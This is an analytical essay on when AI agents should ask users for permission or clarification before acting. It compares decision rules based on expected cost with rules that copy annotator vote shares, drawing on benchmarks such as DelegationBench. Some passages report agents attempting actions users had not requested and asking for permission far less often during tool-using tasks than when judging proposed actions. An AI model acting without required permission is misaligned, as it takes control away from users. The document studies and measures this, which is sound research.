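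Drawing a ballot at random never selects a compromise that everybody likes but nobody ranks first. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, try to repair this defect. In their proposal, a person unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a rule they call proportional chances voting. Since even a small group's votes carry some chance of winning, a majority has a reason to offer that group a compromise.

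In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view that favours the pie, and the rest to views that forbid it. The only view that requires the curry has 10% credence, but no delegate would strongly object to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry.

They then remove the lottery. The delegates bargain as if chance will decide, but the option with the most votes simply wins, so an option almost everyone rejects can't be chosen by bad luck. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum essay calls this step "a bit too ad hoc" and objects that it gives up much of the appeal of random voting. That is a reasonable complaint about the theory, but the bargain is the useful part for an agent. The annotators who would delete the file lose little from one question, and those who would ask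 may care less about moves to the Trash. The two groups could agree that the agent always asks before permanent deletions and never before reversible moves, which both would probably prefer to a coin toss in each case.

### One mistake made by every copy

The animals in Brennan and Lo's model gained from randomising because bad weather struck them all at once. Copies of an agent can be in the same position. Suppose a company runs one agent for many users, and there is a 0.04 probability that a software update has turned a kind of leftover file into one that programs need. If it has, deleting the file is wrong for every user. As before, let c = 1 and C = 20.

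For one user, deleting has an expected cost of 0.8 and asking costs 1, so the agent should delete. Multiplying by the number of users changes nothing. But the harm may grow faster than the number of errors, for instance because the support staff can restore a few files a day and not a million. To represent this, let the harm be the square of the average loss per user. If the update did change the files, the average loss at asking rate q is q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 19q. If it didn't, the average loss is just q. The expected harm is therefore

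H(q) = 0.04(20 − 19q)² + 0.96q²

This is a curve, so its lowest point can lie between the ends. Setting the slope to zero gives 30.8q = 30.4, or q ≈ 0.987.

| Asking rate | Average loss if the files are needed | Average loss if they are not | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 6.30 |
| 0.987 | 1.25 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A mix is best, so shared errors are an exception to the rule against mixing. But the mix is less than 0.3% better than always asking. Deleting was the best choice in the calculation for a single user, and nearly all of the benefit comes from moving away from it. If each user's file had an independent 4% chance of being needed, the average loss from deleting would be very close to 0.8 every time, the harm would be 0.64, and the agent should never ask.

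The votes don't appear in the formula. With these costs, the best rate falls to 0.28 if the shared fact has a probability of 0.001 and reaches 1 at a probability of 0.05, above which the agent should always ask. It would equal an ask share of 0.4 only by coincidence, at a probability of about 0.0017.

The company doesn't need random choices to get the mix, either. It could choose in advance which 13 copies in every 1,000 go ahead without asking, provided their users are typical. It could do much better than any fixed rate by having a few copies ask first while the rest wait. The files are either safe to delete for everyone or for no one, so the other copies can use those answers to decide whether to delete them.

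## What a split among annotators measures

Even if the votes shouldn't determine how often the agent asks, they may be useful evidence of what users want and how much a mistake would harm them. How useful they are depends on why the annotators disagreed, which a four-to-six split alone doesn't show.

Suppose each annotator follows the cost rule with their own numbers. Annotator i believes that the user wants the file with probability p_i, and puts the cost of a question at c_i and the cost of losing the file at C_i. The ask share is then

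s = the share of annotators for whom p_i > c_i/C_i

A vote shows only whether the annotator thinks p is above or below their threshold for asking, so s is not an estimate of p. With the earlier costs, c = 1 and C = 20, that threshold is 0.05. If all ten annotators have these costs, they all vote to ask when they think p is 0.06, which gives s = 1, and none do when they think it is 0.04, which gives s = 0.

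An annotator who votes to ask may still expect the answer to be yes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who set standing rules for an assistant chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then tried actions they had not requested, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them.

### Four panels with the same vote

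*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists several reasons why careful annotators give different labels. The item may be ambiguous, the annotator may be unsure, people may really disagree, or more than one answer may be right. In ask-or-act decisions, annotators can hold different beliefs about what the user wants, weigh the costs differently, answer inconsistently, or fill the gaps in a short description with different details. The table shows an invented panel for each of these last four sources of disagreement. In every panel, a question costs 1 and four of the ten annotators vote to ask.

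| Source of the split | Six who would delete | Four who would ask | Expected cost of deleting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | p = 0.02, C = 20 | p = 0.2, C = 20 | 1.84 on average | Ask |
| Costs | p = 0.1, C = 5 | p = 0.1, C = 50 | 2.3 on average | Ask |
| Inconsistency | p = 0.04, C = 20 | p = 0.04, C = 20 | 0.8 | Delete |
| Readings | Imagine a scratch file: p = 0.01, C = 20 | Imagine a week's results: p = 0.3, C = 20 | 0.2 or 6 | Depends on the file |

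An asking rate of 0.4 gives the best matching score for all four panels, but the action with the lowest expected cost differs between panels. For the panel that read the case differently, that action depends on something that can't be learned from the votes.

### When beliefs differ

If the panel splits over beliefs, at least some of the annotators are wrong, because the chance that this kind of user wants this kind of file can't be both 2% and 20%. An agent that matches the split will sometimes act on one estimate and sometimes on the other, while an agent that minimises expected cost can average them. The average is 9.2%, above the 5% threshold for asking, so the second agent asks.

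Pooling, though, requires each annotator's estimate of p, not just their vote. If six annotators put p at 0.04 and four put it at 0.06, the votes are the same, but the average is 0.048 and deleting has the lower expected cost. Looking for evidence that settles the matter, such as when the user last opened the file, is better still. A split over beliefs should shrink when everyone sees the same evidence.

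People respond to uncertainty and stakes when they decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants imagined requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask or to act. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher when the request left some doubt, such as when there were two cabinets instead of one. More doubt, such as a third cabinet, did not raise them further. Ratings for asking also rose by about 4 points when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. These averages don't explain why two people differ over the same request.

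A survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, gets closer because it recorded beliefs and decisions separately. Participants picked the data they thought an assistant needed for a task and decided whether it could have each item. They could agree or refuse, and either make that decision permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. The percentages below combine their answers.

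| Task needed the data | Participant thought so | Would share it this time | Wanted the assistant to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 51.2% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 60.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 42.1% |

Beliefs strongly affected sharing, especially when the task didn't need the data. They had less effect on whether people wanted another question. When the task needed the data, about half wanted one whatever they believed. The comparison is rough because it mixes many kinds of data, and people may have doubted that the task needed the more sensitive kinds. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement about asking comes from something other than these beliefs.

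### When costs differ

In the panel that splits over costs, everyone agrees that p = 0.1 and that a question costs 1. But 60% put the cost of losing the file at 5, so deleting it has an expected cost of 0.5 and they would delete it. The other 40% put the cost at 50, so deleting it has an expected cost of 5 and they would ask. Nobody has to be mistaken for the groups to disagree, and more evidence about the file wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

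| What the agent does | Cost to the 60% | Cost to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks in 40% of runs | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.78 |
| Always deletes | 0.5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Knows the user's group and asks only the 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

When the agent doesn't know which group a user belongs to, always asking has the lowest expected cost. An agent that knows the group has a lower cost still. It asks in 40% of cases, as often as the matching agent, but at less than half the cost, because it asks the people who want to be asked. Not knowing the user's group adds 0.3 to the expected cost per file. A single question about how the user wants the agent to treat such files costs 1, so by the fourth file it has saved more than it cost.

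There is good evidence that people differ in this lasting way. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about how much of their work they would hand to AI. In 74% of responses, nothing AI produced could take effect without the developer's approval. In 10%, AI could proceed unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could work with almost no human involvement. The type of work, developers' views of it and their measured traits together explained 7% of the variation. Adding a personal baseline for each developer to the statistical model raised this to 49%. Developers who tolerated more risk or had more experience with AI accepted more autonomy.

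Many of the developers' reasons had nothing to do with the chance of a mistake. One enjoyed coding and didn't want to give it up. Another was wary of handing over code review because "marking my approval puts my name on it". In the cost model, such reasons belong in the penalty w for acting without permission. The survey covers only one company, and it measured general preferences about kinds of work, so it can't show how the same people would vote on a particular deletion.

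Drivers also disagree about how much independence an in-car agent should have. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people rated this for each of the agent's functions, and no single level was a clear favourite. A person's caution also depends on the action. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) let an agent retrieve files freely, but nearly all of them wanted to confirm before it sent an email. An agent therefore has to learn a user's costs separately for different kinds of action.

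### Whether costs can be averaged across people

The average of 2.3 for always deleting is meaningful only if a cost of 50 for one person is ten times as bad as a cost of 5 for another. We can't check this from the votes, because each person's choice depends only on the ratio of their own two costs. Someone who assigns a cost of 1 to a question and 50 to a lost file will vote the same way as someone who assigns 0.1 and 5.

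Suppose the cautious 40% are of the second kind, who mind losing a file as much as everyone else but hardly mind questions. Always asking then has an average cost of 0.64 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1), while always deleting has an average cost of 0.5. The agent should now delete, even though everyone's beliefs and votes are the same as before.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that even for one person, there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door. To compare between people, a developer could measure the time a question takes against the time needed to recreate the file. But that leaves out distress, and a minute matters more to some people than to others. Using money instead would give rich users more weight in the average, because they can pay more to avoid an interruption.

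One argument for averaging is that the agent doesn't know which group its user belongs to. If people had to choose a policy before learning their own group, and accepted the figures of 5 and 50, they would choose to be asked, because the expected cost would be 1 instead of 2.3. But real users know which group they are in. Compared with never asking, always asking raises the expected cost per file by 0.5 for each of the 60% and lowers it by 4 for each of the 40%. It seems reasonable to expect the 60% to accept this, but that is a judgment about fairness, which the arithmetic doesn't prove.

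Averages are also sensitive to extreme claims. If 99% of users put C at 5 and 1% put it at 5,000, deleting has an average expected cost of about 5.5, so the agent asks everybody. Users who know this have a reason to exaggerate. A developer can cap the stated costs, but choosing the cap is another judgment about whose losses count.

An agent that can treat users separately avoids most of these comparisons, because it needs only each user's ratio of C to c. For a new user or a shared folder, someone has to compare costs across people or decide whose costs to use.

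### When the same person would answer differently

In the panel with inconsistent annotators, all ten think that deleting has an expected cost of 0.8. This is only slightly lower than the cost of a question, so each of them votes to ask on four days out of ten. An agent that matches the split has an expected cost of 0.88. Its regret is small, but it reproduces an inconsistency that none of the annotators would defend. If the annotators had been clicking carelessly, their votes would contain no information about the case.

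Tsvilodub and colleagues built this kind of randomness into a model of their other experiment. A customer in a bar asks what drinks there are, and the bartender can list everything, mention one kind of drink, or ask what the customer likes. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with R, the amount the bartender expects to lose by answering now instead of with full information:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(R − k)))

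The fitted values were about τ = 3.6 and k = 0.18. When the list is long and the customer's taste is unclear, R is about 0.32 and the model gives a 62% chance of asking, so a crowd of identical bartenders would split 62 to 38. But each of the 125 participants saw each condition only once, so a similar split could also arise if 62% of people always ask and 38% never do.

Only asking the same person again can distinguish the two. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should measure how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that researchers rarely measure annotators' agreement with themselves.

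The few results come from unrelated tasks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people judged some images again after five months. The rank correlation between a person's old and new judgments was 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Some of the apparent disagreement between people therefore came from individuals judging the same image differently at different times.

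Shvets had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role, three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. She measured agreement between the expert's attempts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their labels, although the expert had written the labelling scheme. This is weak evidence about other annotators, because the study tested only one person, on ancient myths.

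Annotators who seem sure of their answers may still be inconsistent. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels if they were undecided, but chose just one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people. That is plausible, but a person can choose a single label today and a different one next month.

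A changed answer may also reflect a real change in costs. How closely practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents depended partly on time and fatigue. Someone who wants to be asked on Monday morning but not on Friday evening may have a higher c on Friday.

### Annotators outside the conversation

Annotators who read a description of someone else's task are overhearers. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) draws on research which found that people in a conversation build their understanding together, while people listening in only receive the result. In the file case, the user may have told the agent last week that the job had failed. Annotators who have only a one-paragraph summary must guess what the file contains, and some will imagine a useless log while others imagine results that took days to compute.

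Madureira and Schlangen tested how much overhearers agree on when to ask, using a drawing game called CoDraw. One player describes a clip-art picture in a chat, and the other tries to recreate it without seeing it. Their earlier paper, *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (2023), found that about 11% of the drawing players' messages asked for clarification of an instruction.

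The 2024 pilot used 90 randomly selected moments from the game. The original player had asked a question in half of them. Three annotators saw one to three turns of the chat, the drawing so far and the available clip art. They then chose what to do next and could type a question. Their asking rates ranged from 36% to 85%.

The pilot measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

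α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is how often two annotators gave different answers about the same moment, and D_e is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For example, if 60% of all answers were "ask", D_e would be 0.48, and an alpha of 0.10 would mean that two annotators disagreed on 43% of moments.

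Alpha among the three annotators was 0.10, and it fell to 0.02 when Madureira and Schlangen counted the original player as a fourth. Alpha was 0.54 among Pochampally's three annotators, who judged whether an agent should act.

The annotators' different asking rates help to explain the low alpha. Someone who asks at 36% of moments and someone who asks at 85% must disagree on at least 49% of them. Whatever the third annotator's rate, the three pairs had to disagree on at least 33% of moments on average, which limits alpha to about 0.35. An alpha of 0.10 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 39% to 45%. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in how readily the annotators ask in general, which might reflect different costs. But they also disagreed about which moments called for a question.

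The annotators were no better at predicting when the original player had asked. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of their questions that matched the player's with the share of the player's questions they caught, was 0.51. Since the player had asked in half of the sample, tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and always asking would score 0.67. Models trained on the game had reached 0.41, but on data where questions were much rarer, so the scores aren't comparable. Researchers including Testoni and Fernández have suggested that such models do poorly partly because human decisions vary so much.

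Madureira and Schlangen distinguish what could be clarified from what a particular person needs clarified. The instruction "Put a tree on the left" doesn't specify the tree's size or type. Whether a player needs to ask about these details depends on what that player has understood and thinks is worth settling.

People agree much more on whether an instruction has a gap than on whether to ask about it. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only 4 (kappa 0.875). They did not label whether they would have asked a clarifying question. An evaluator can therefore get near-unanimous labels on whether an instruction has a gap but a split vote on whether to ask about it, and only the vote on asking gives an ask share.

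The pilot is too small to support strong conclusions. Its three annotators were a convenience sample: two student assistants from the researchers' lab and an acquaintance of one of them. With so few people, one unusually inquisitive annotator can produce most of the spread. The interface was simpler than the real game, and a misplaced tree does far less harm than a deleted file. Nobody judged the same moment twice, so part of the disagreement may come from individual annotators being inconsistent. Madureira and Schlangen call the results preliminary and ask for larger, standardised experiments.

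If annotators split because they only overheard the conversation, the share who voted to ask is a poor target for an agent that took part in it. Matching that share would copy the annotators' guesses about details the agent may already know. An agent that minimises expected cost should estimate p from the full conversation and give the votes little weight.

### Data that would separate the four sources

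None of the studies above put the same ask-or-act case to the same person twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) shows how researchers could do it. In up to ten sessions, its participants chose which patient should get a transplant, and every session repeated some of the same choices among many new ones.

For the file, two answers from different people differ 48% of the time when s = 0.4, since 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If two answers given by the same person some weeks apart differ 12% of the time, inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the variation. If the same person's answers also differ 48% of the time, there are no stable differences between people.

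To separate beliefs from costs, researchers could ask each annotator how likely the user is to want the file, and how many interruptions they would accept to prevent the loss of one wanted file. They could then recalculate the votes, replacing each annotator's belief with the panel's average. This would make all ten annotators vote to ask in the panel that split over beliefs, but would change no votes in the panel that split over costs. People may make up numbers to justify a vote they have already cast, so some annotators should give their numbers before they vote.

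Asking annotators for written reasons would help identify where their readings differ. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. This exposed errors that had looked like legitimate variation. Even so, an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained after the annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after they reviewed each other's. In the file example, a researcher could also show half of the annotators the whole conversation and the other half a summary. If the first group's votes are less divided, missing context caused part of the split.

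The trial described earlier, in which the agent asks before every deletion, would measure what users want rather than why annotators disagree. Users may approve deletions hastily, so the agent should keep a recoverable copy and ask again a few weeks later, when they have had time to miss the file. It should also ask whether the question was worth the interruption, to help estimate c. The trial has to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 users want the file, the 95% interval for p runs from about 5.5% to 17.5%, and its lower end is only just above the 5% threshold for asking.

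## What tests of agents show about the two scores

An evaluator who reports only the matching score may be unable to tell the best agent from the worst. For example, suppose an agent faces a set of file deletions with the usual costs, c = 1 and C = 20. In half the cases, the probability that the user wants the file is 0.1, so the agent should ask. In the other half, it is 0.02, so the agent should delete the file. In each case, four in ten annotators would ask.

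| Agent | Mean matching score | Mean expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in 40% of runs | 0 | 1.12 |
| Cost-optimal: asks only when p = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Exact opposite: asks only when p = 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.50 |
| Never asks | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Always asks | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The agents with the lowest and highest cost tie on the matching score, and an agent that never asks scores better than both. The matching score doesn't reveal which half an agent asks in, because the votes are the same in both halves.

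The matching score becomes informative about cost when annotators are more likely to ask in cases where asking has the lower expected cost. If 90% of annotators would ask when p = 0.1 and only 10% when p = 0.02, the cost-optimal agent has a mean matching score of 0.01, and an agent that always does the opposite has 0.81. When the two kinds of case are equally common, the difference between these agents' mean scores is always s₁ − s₂, where s₁ is the share of annotators who would ask in cases where asking has the lower expected cost and s₂ is the share who would ask in the other cases. The difference is 0.8 in this example and zero in the table.

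Matching also compares better with an agent that makes mistakes when the votes are informative. Asking in 90% of runs for one kind of case and 10% for the other has a mean cost of 0.78. An agent that tries to minimise cost but picks the wrong action in a fraction x of each kind of case has a mean cost of 0.70 + 0.80x, so matching has the lower mean cost once x exceeds 10%. With the uninformative votes in the table, x would have to exceed 52.5%. But with the informative votes, an agent that asks whenever most annotators would ask reaches the minimum mean cost of 0.70 without randomising.

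Two facts about real agents therefore matter a great deal: how well people's votes track the costs, and how often agents misjudge a case.

### Ten models and three annotators

In DelegationBench, Pochampally compared models' choices with the votes of three annotators. Each of the 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. Models and annotators chose between acting, asking for permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. Ten models judged every scenario five times, which gives a rough asking rate for each.

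The benchmark also contains 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each meant to differ in one feature. There are 12 pairs for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how high the stakes are, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 PM. The user asked for that change in one version, but in the other only asked the agent to look for and report conflicts.

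The table shows how often each model chose the annotators' majority label, and its Brier score against their vote shares. The Brier score is the matching score extended to four responses, so lower is better. "Pairs" is the share of matched pairs in which the model acted less often in the version designed to call for more caution. The last two columns cover 48 scenarios that the models first judged and then carried out with tools.

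| Model | Majority agreement | Brier score | Pairs | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 0.336 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 0.415 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 0.463 | 56.3% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 0.546 | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 0.545 | 62.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
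| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0.547 | 64.6% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 0.455 | 70.8% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 0.599 | 56.3% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 0.599 | 64.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 0.648 | 56.3% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule, after seeing the scenarios, to show how little agreement with the majority label can mean. The rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about something missing. If not, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction. Otherwise it acts. The rule chose the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

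Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has the best agreement and the best Brier score, has a similar weakness. In all 12 stakes pairs, it acted exactly as often in the high-stakes version as in the low-stakes version. Across the ten models, those that agreed more with the annotators tended to adjust to the stakes in fewer pairs (a rank correlation of −0.53), but ten models are too few for this to be strong evidence.

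Responding to more pairs doesn't prove that an agent has a lower expected cost either. A higher C changes the cost-optimal action only if it raises pC above c, so an agent that minimizes expected cost will sometimes do the same thing in both versions. Many of the pairs are also flawed. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility changed something else as well. When only the clean stakes pairs are counted, the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting shrinks from 42 points to 12, while the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's grows from 65 points to 100.

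The same pairs give a first indication of whether votes track costs. The share of annotators who would act fell as intended in 20 of the 48 pairs and stayed the same in 27. It fell in 9 of the 12 pairs that varied whether the user had requested the action, but in only 11 of the 36 that varied the consequences or the audience. Votes therefore seem only loosely connected to costs, but three votes are too few to detect a small shift in opinion. The share also had little room to fall in the stakes pairs, because the majority already opposed acting in 90% of the low-stakes versions.

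None of these tests included an agent that reproduces human disagreement. When the annotators split two to one, the models gave the same response in all five runs 81% of the time, about as often as when the annotators were unanimous (78%). An agent that matched the split, choosing one response with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, would do so only 14% of the time.

### How the question changes the score

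The asking rate also depends on how the evaluator formats the question. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats that were meant to be equivalent, including a menu, a shorter menu and an open question. Changing the format shifted the rate of acting by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, the least affected model, and by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected.

Varying the order of the options brought every model closer to the annotators' votes. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's Brier score on these scenarios by 0.248. The best and worst models in the main study differed by 0.312, so changing the order of the options can matter nearly as much as changing the model. An expected cost calculated from the same answers would also be sensitive to the order, because it too depends on how often the model asks.

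The gap between how models judge actions and how they act is more serious. In the second part of the study, the models received the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, and could ask the user a question at any time. All ten asked for permission less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which matched the annotators most closely when judging, dropped from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. Only GPT-OSS-20B asked less often during the tasks.

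The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. A model that acts has to construct its own action instead of being shown one, and it gets no reminder that permission might matter. But a matching score based on judgments evidently poorly predicts how often the same model will stop and ask during a task.

### Putting a price on the errors

DelegationBench counts how often a model acts when the majority would not, and how often it holds back when the majority would act. Pochampally does not estimate how much worse one error is than the other, so the benchmark has no cost model.

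A reader can compare the models' costs by assuming that acting wrongly costs k times as much as holding back needlessly and that the majority label is correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then has the lowest total cost of the ten models if k is above 0.93. Gemini 3.6 Flash has the lowest between 0.27 and 0.93, Claude Sonnet 5 between 0.03 and 0.27, and GPT-5.6 Sol below 0.03. For most users k is surely above 1, so Flash-Lite would have the lowest cost for them.

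That conclusion depends on assigning the same cost to every wrong action, even though losing a thesis is worse than losing a thumbnail. Flash-Lite didn't respond to the stakes, so its ranking is the most likely to change if the cost varies from case to case. Testing this would require a separate cost for each scenario and some evidence of what users wanted. The annotators' majority is a stand-in for both.

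### A direct comparison in a drawing game

An earlier experiment, reported in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024), did measure outcomes. It compared a model that asks where people asked with one that asks when it is uncertain. The experiment used CoDraw, the drawing game in which annotators had trouble agreeing on when to ask. A small neural network played the person who draws, and had to make each clip-art picture small, medium or large. When it asked for a picture's size, it always got the correct answer.

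| When the model asked about size | Pictures with the correct size |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where the human player had asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a second model, trained on people's choices, predicted a question | 80.1% |
| When its own uncertainty was above a high threshold | 82.4% |
| When it was above a medium threshold | 86.0% |
| When it was above a low threshold | 87.3% |

Copying the human player amounts to following one randomly chosen person, which is close to what a matching agent does. Copying brought almost no benefit, partly because people seldom asked about size. Of 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture without giving its size, only 23% led to any question, and about a quarter of those questions were about size.

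The comparison with the trained predictor is fairer, because the predictor asked about 1.5 questions per game. The model that asked when its uncertainty passed the high threshold asked only about one per game and still got more sizes right. When Testoni and Fernández held the number of questions equal, the predictor did about as well as asking at random turns, while asking when the model was uncertain did clearly better. The predictor apparently learned little from people that helped it decide when this model needed help.

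The model's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at predicting when a human player would ask, with an average precision of 0.188 compared with 0.142 for chance. (Average precision is higher when a predictor ranks the turns with questions above the rest.) This is probably because people ask about what they themselves don't know. A person who can guess the size of a tree from the rest of the scene has no reason to ask about it, even if the model can't guess.

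People's choices are also hard to learn. In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) used a stronger design but reached an average precision of only about 0.42. They note that the games mix the habits of many players, and they recommend judging a policy by its effect on the game.

Testoni and Fernández didn't compare the harm of a question with the harm of an error, but their results allow a rough estimate of how many extra questions it takes to prevent one error. With about six pictures per scene, moving from the high threshold to the medium one added 1.2 questions per game and prevented about 0.22 size errors, or one error for about every six extra questions. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one added another 1.2 questions but prevented only about 0.08 errors, or one for about every 16. So the low threshold, which has the best accuracy in the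 table, is worth using only if a wrong size is at least 16 times as bad as a question, which is probably not the case in a casual drawing game.

The experiment was also limited to one small model and, in the main comparison, one kind of question. The predictor had learned from every kind of question that people asked, which put it at some disadvantage when it could ask only about size. More accurate sizes raised the whole drawing's similarity to the original only from 3.31 to 3.40, on a scale that ends at 5. The experiment is good evidence that copying people's questions can fail, but weaker evidence about what an agent with access to a mailbox and a delete command should do.

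### When a model's uncertainty is a poor guide

Having a model ask when it is uncertain works only if it is more uncertain when it is about to make a mistake. This is at best partly true of newer models. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in a puzzle where a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it from 24 similar ones. When the pieces were shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

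The researchers separately had each model state the probability that each piece was the right one. Vaguer instructions made the probabilities more spread out, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty, because the models often became confident about the wrong look-alike.

Overall, the uncertainty only weakly separated wrong placements from correct ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong placement has higher uncertainty than a random correct one, was between 0.55 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Flagging the more uncertain half of the turns would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also flag 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

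A signal this weak would rarely change a cost-minimising agent's decision. GPT-4.1 placed the wrong piece 47% of the time. If the rule catches 60% of errors and flags 45% of correct placements, the chance of an error is about 54% on flagged turns and 39% on the rest. If a question always prevents the error, the agent should ask only on flagged turns when a wrong placement costs between about 1.9 and 2.6 times as much as a question. It should always ask when the ratio is higher and never ask when it is lower.

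Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether such a signal helps people. They showed recorded turns to 210 participants, who said whether they would accept the model's placement. With the model's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones. The researchers then added an accurate description of the chosen piece and, on about half of the wrong turns, an expression of doubt. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only to 74%. But they had used the answer key to decide where to add the doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and only 60% of the correct ones.

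These results count against the assumption that an agent can estimate p accurately enough to minimise expected cost. They don't show that matching would do better, because no model in the study tried to ask as often as people would. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well placed. With images, it asked on 22% of the turns where the model in the original game had picked the wrong piece, and on 11% of the turns where that model had picked the right one.

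### Tasks with the right answer built in

Paired tasks rely on neither the votes nor the model's assessment of itself. *Asking Earns Nothing* takes its pairs of complete and incomplete requests from an existing test, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In one pair, only the complete request specifies which stock to buy. The leaderboard's scoring program skips the incomplete request, so a model loses no points for guessing on it.

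The researchers scored the skipped decision on 223 pairs. They counted a model as acting if it attempted a change and as holding back otherwise.

| Model | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Average | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
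| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 52.0% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

The model that made the best decisions came sixth of seven on the official score. "Holding back" could include silence or a refusal, so the researchers had deepseek-v4-flash, one of the seven models in the table, classify the replies. It labeled 86.5% of them as asking for the missing information or saying that the needed tool was missing.

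The researchers checked the right answers for 231 candidate pairs by hand, without looking at any model's output. They removed eight pairs in which acting was correct, for instance because the user had stated the missing value earlier in the conversation. In another 27 pairs, the incomplete request also contained a step that the model could safely carry out. Giving credit for those steps, and for reaching the goal without a missing tool, raised every model's average by three to five points, and gpt-5.4 still ranked first. Anyone who doubts a label can compare the two requests and see what is missing, but a split vote doesn't allow a comparable check.

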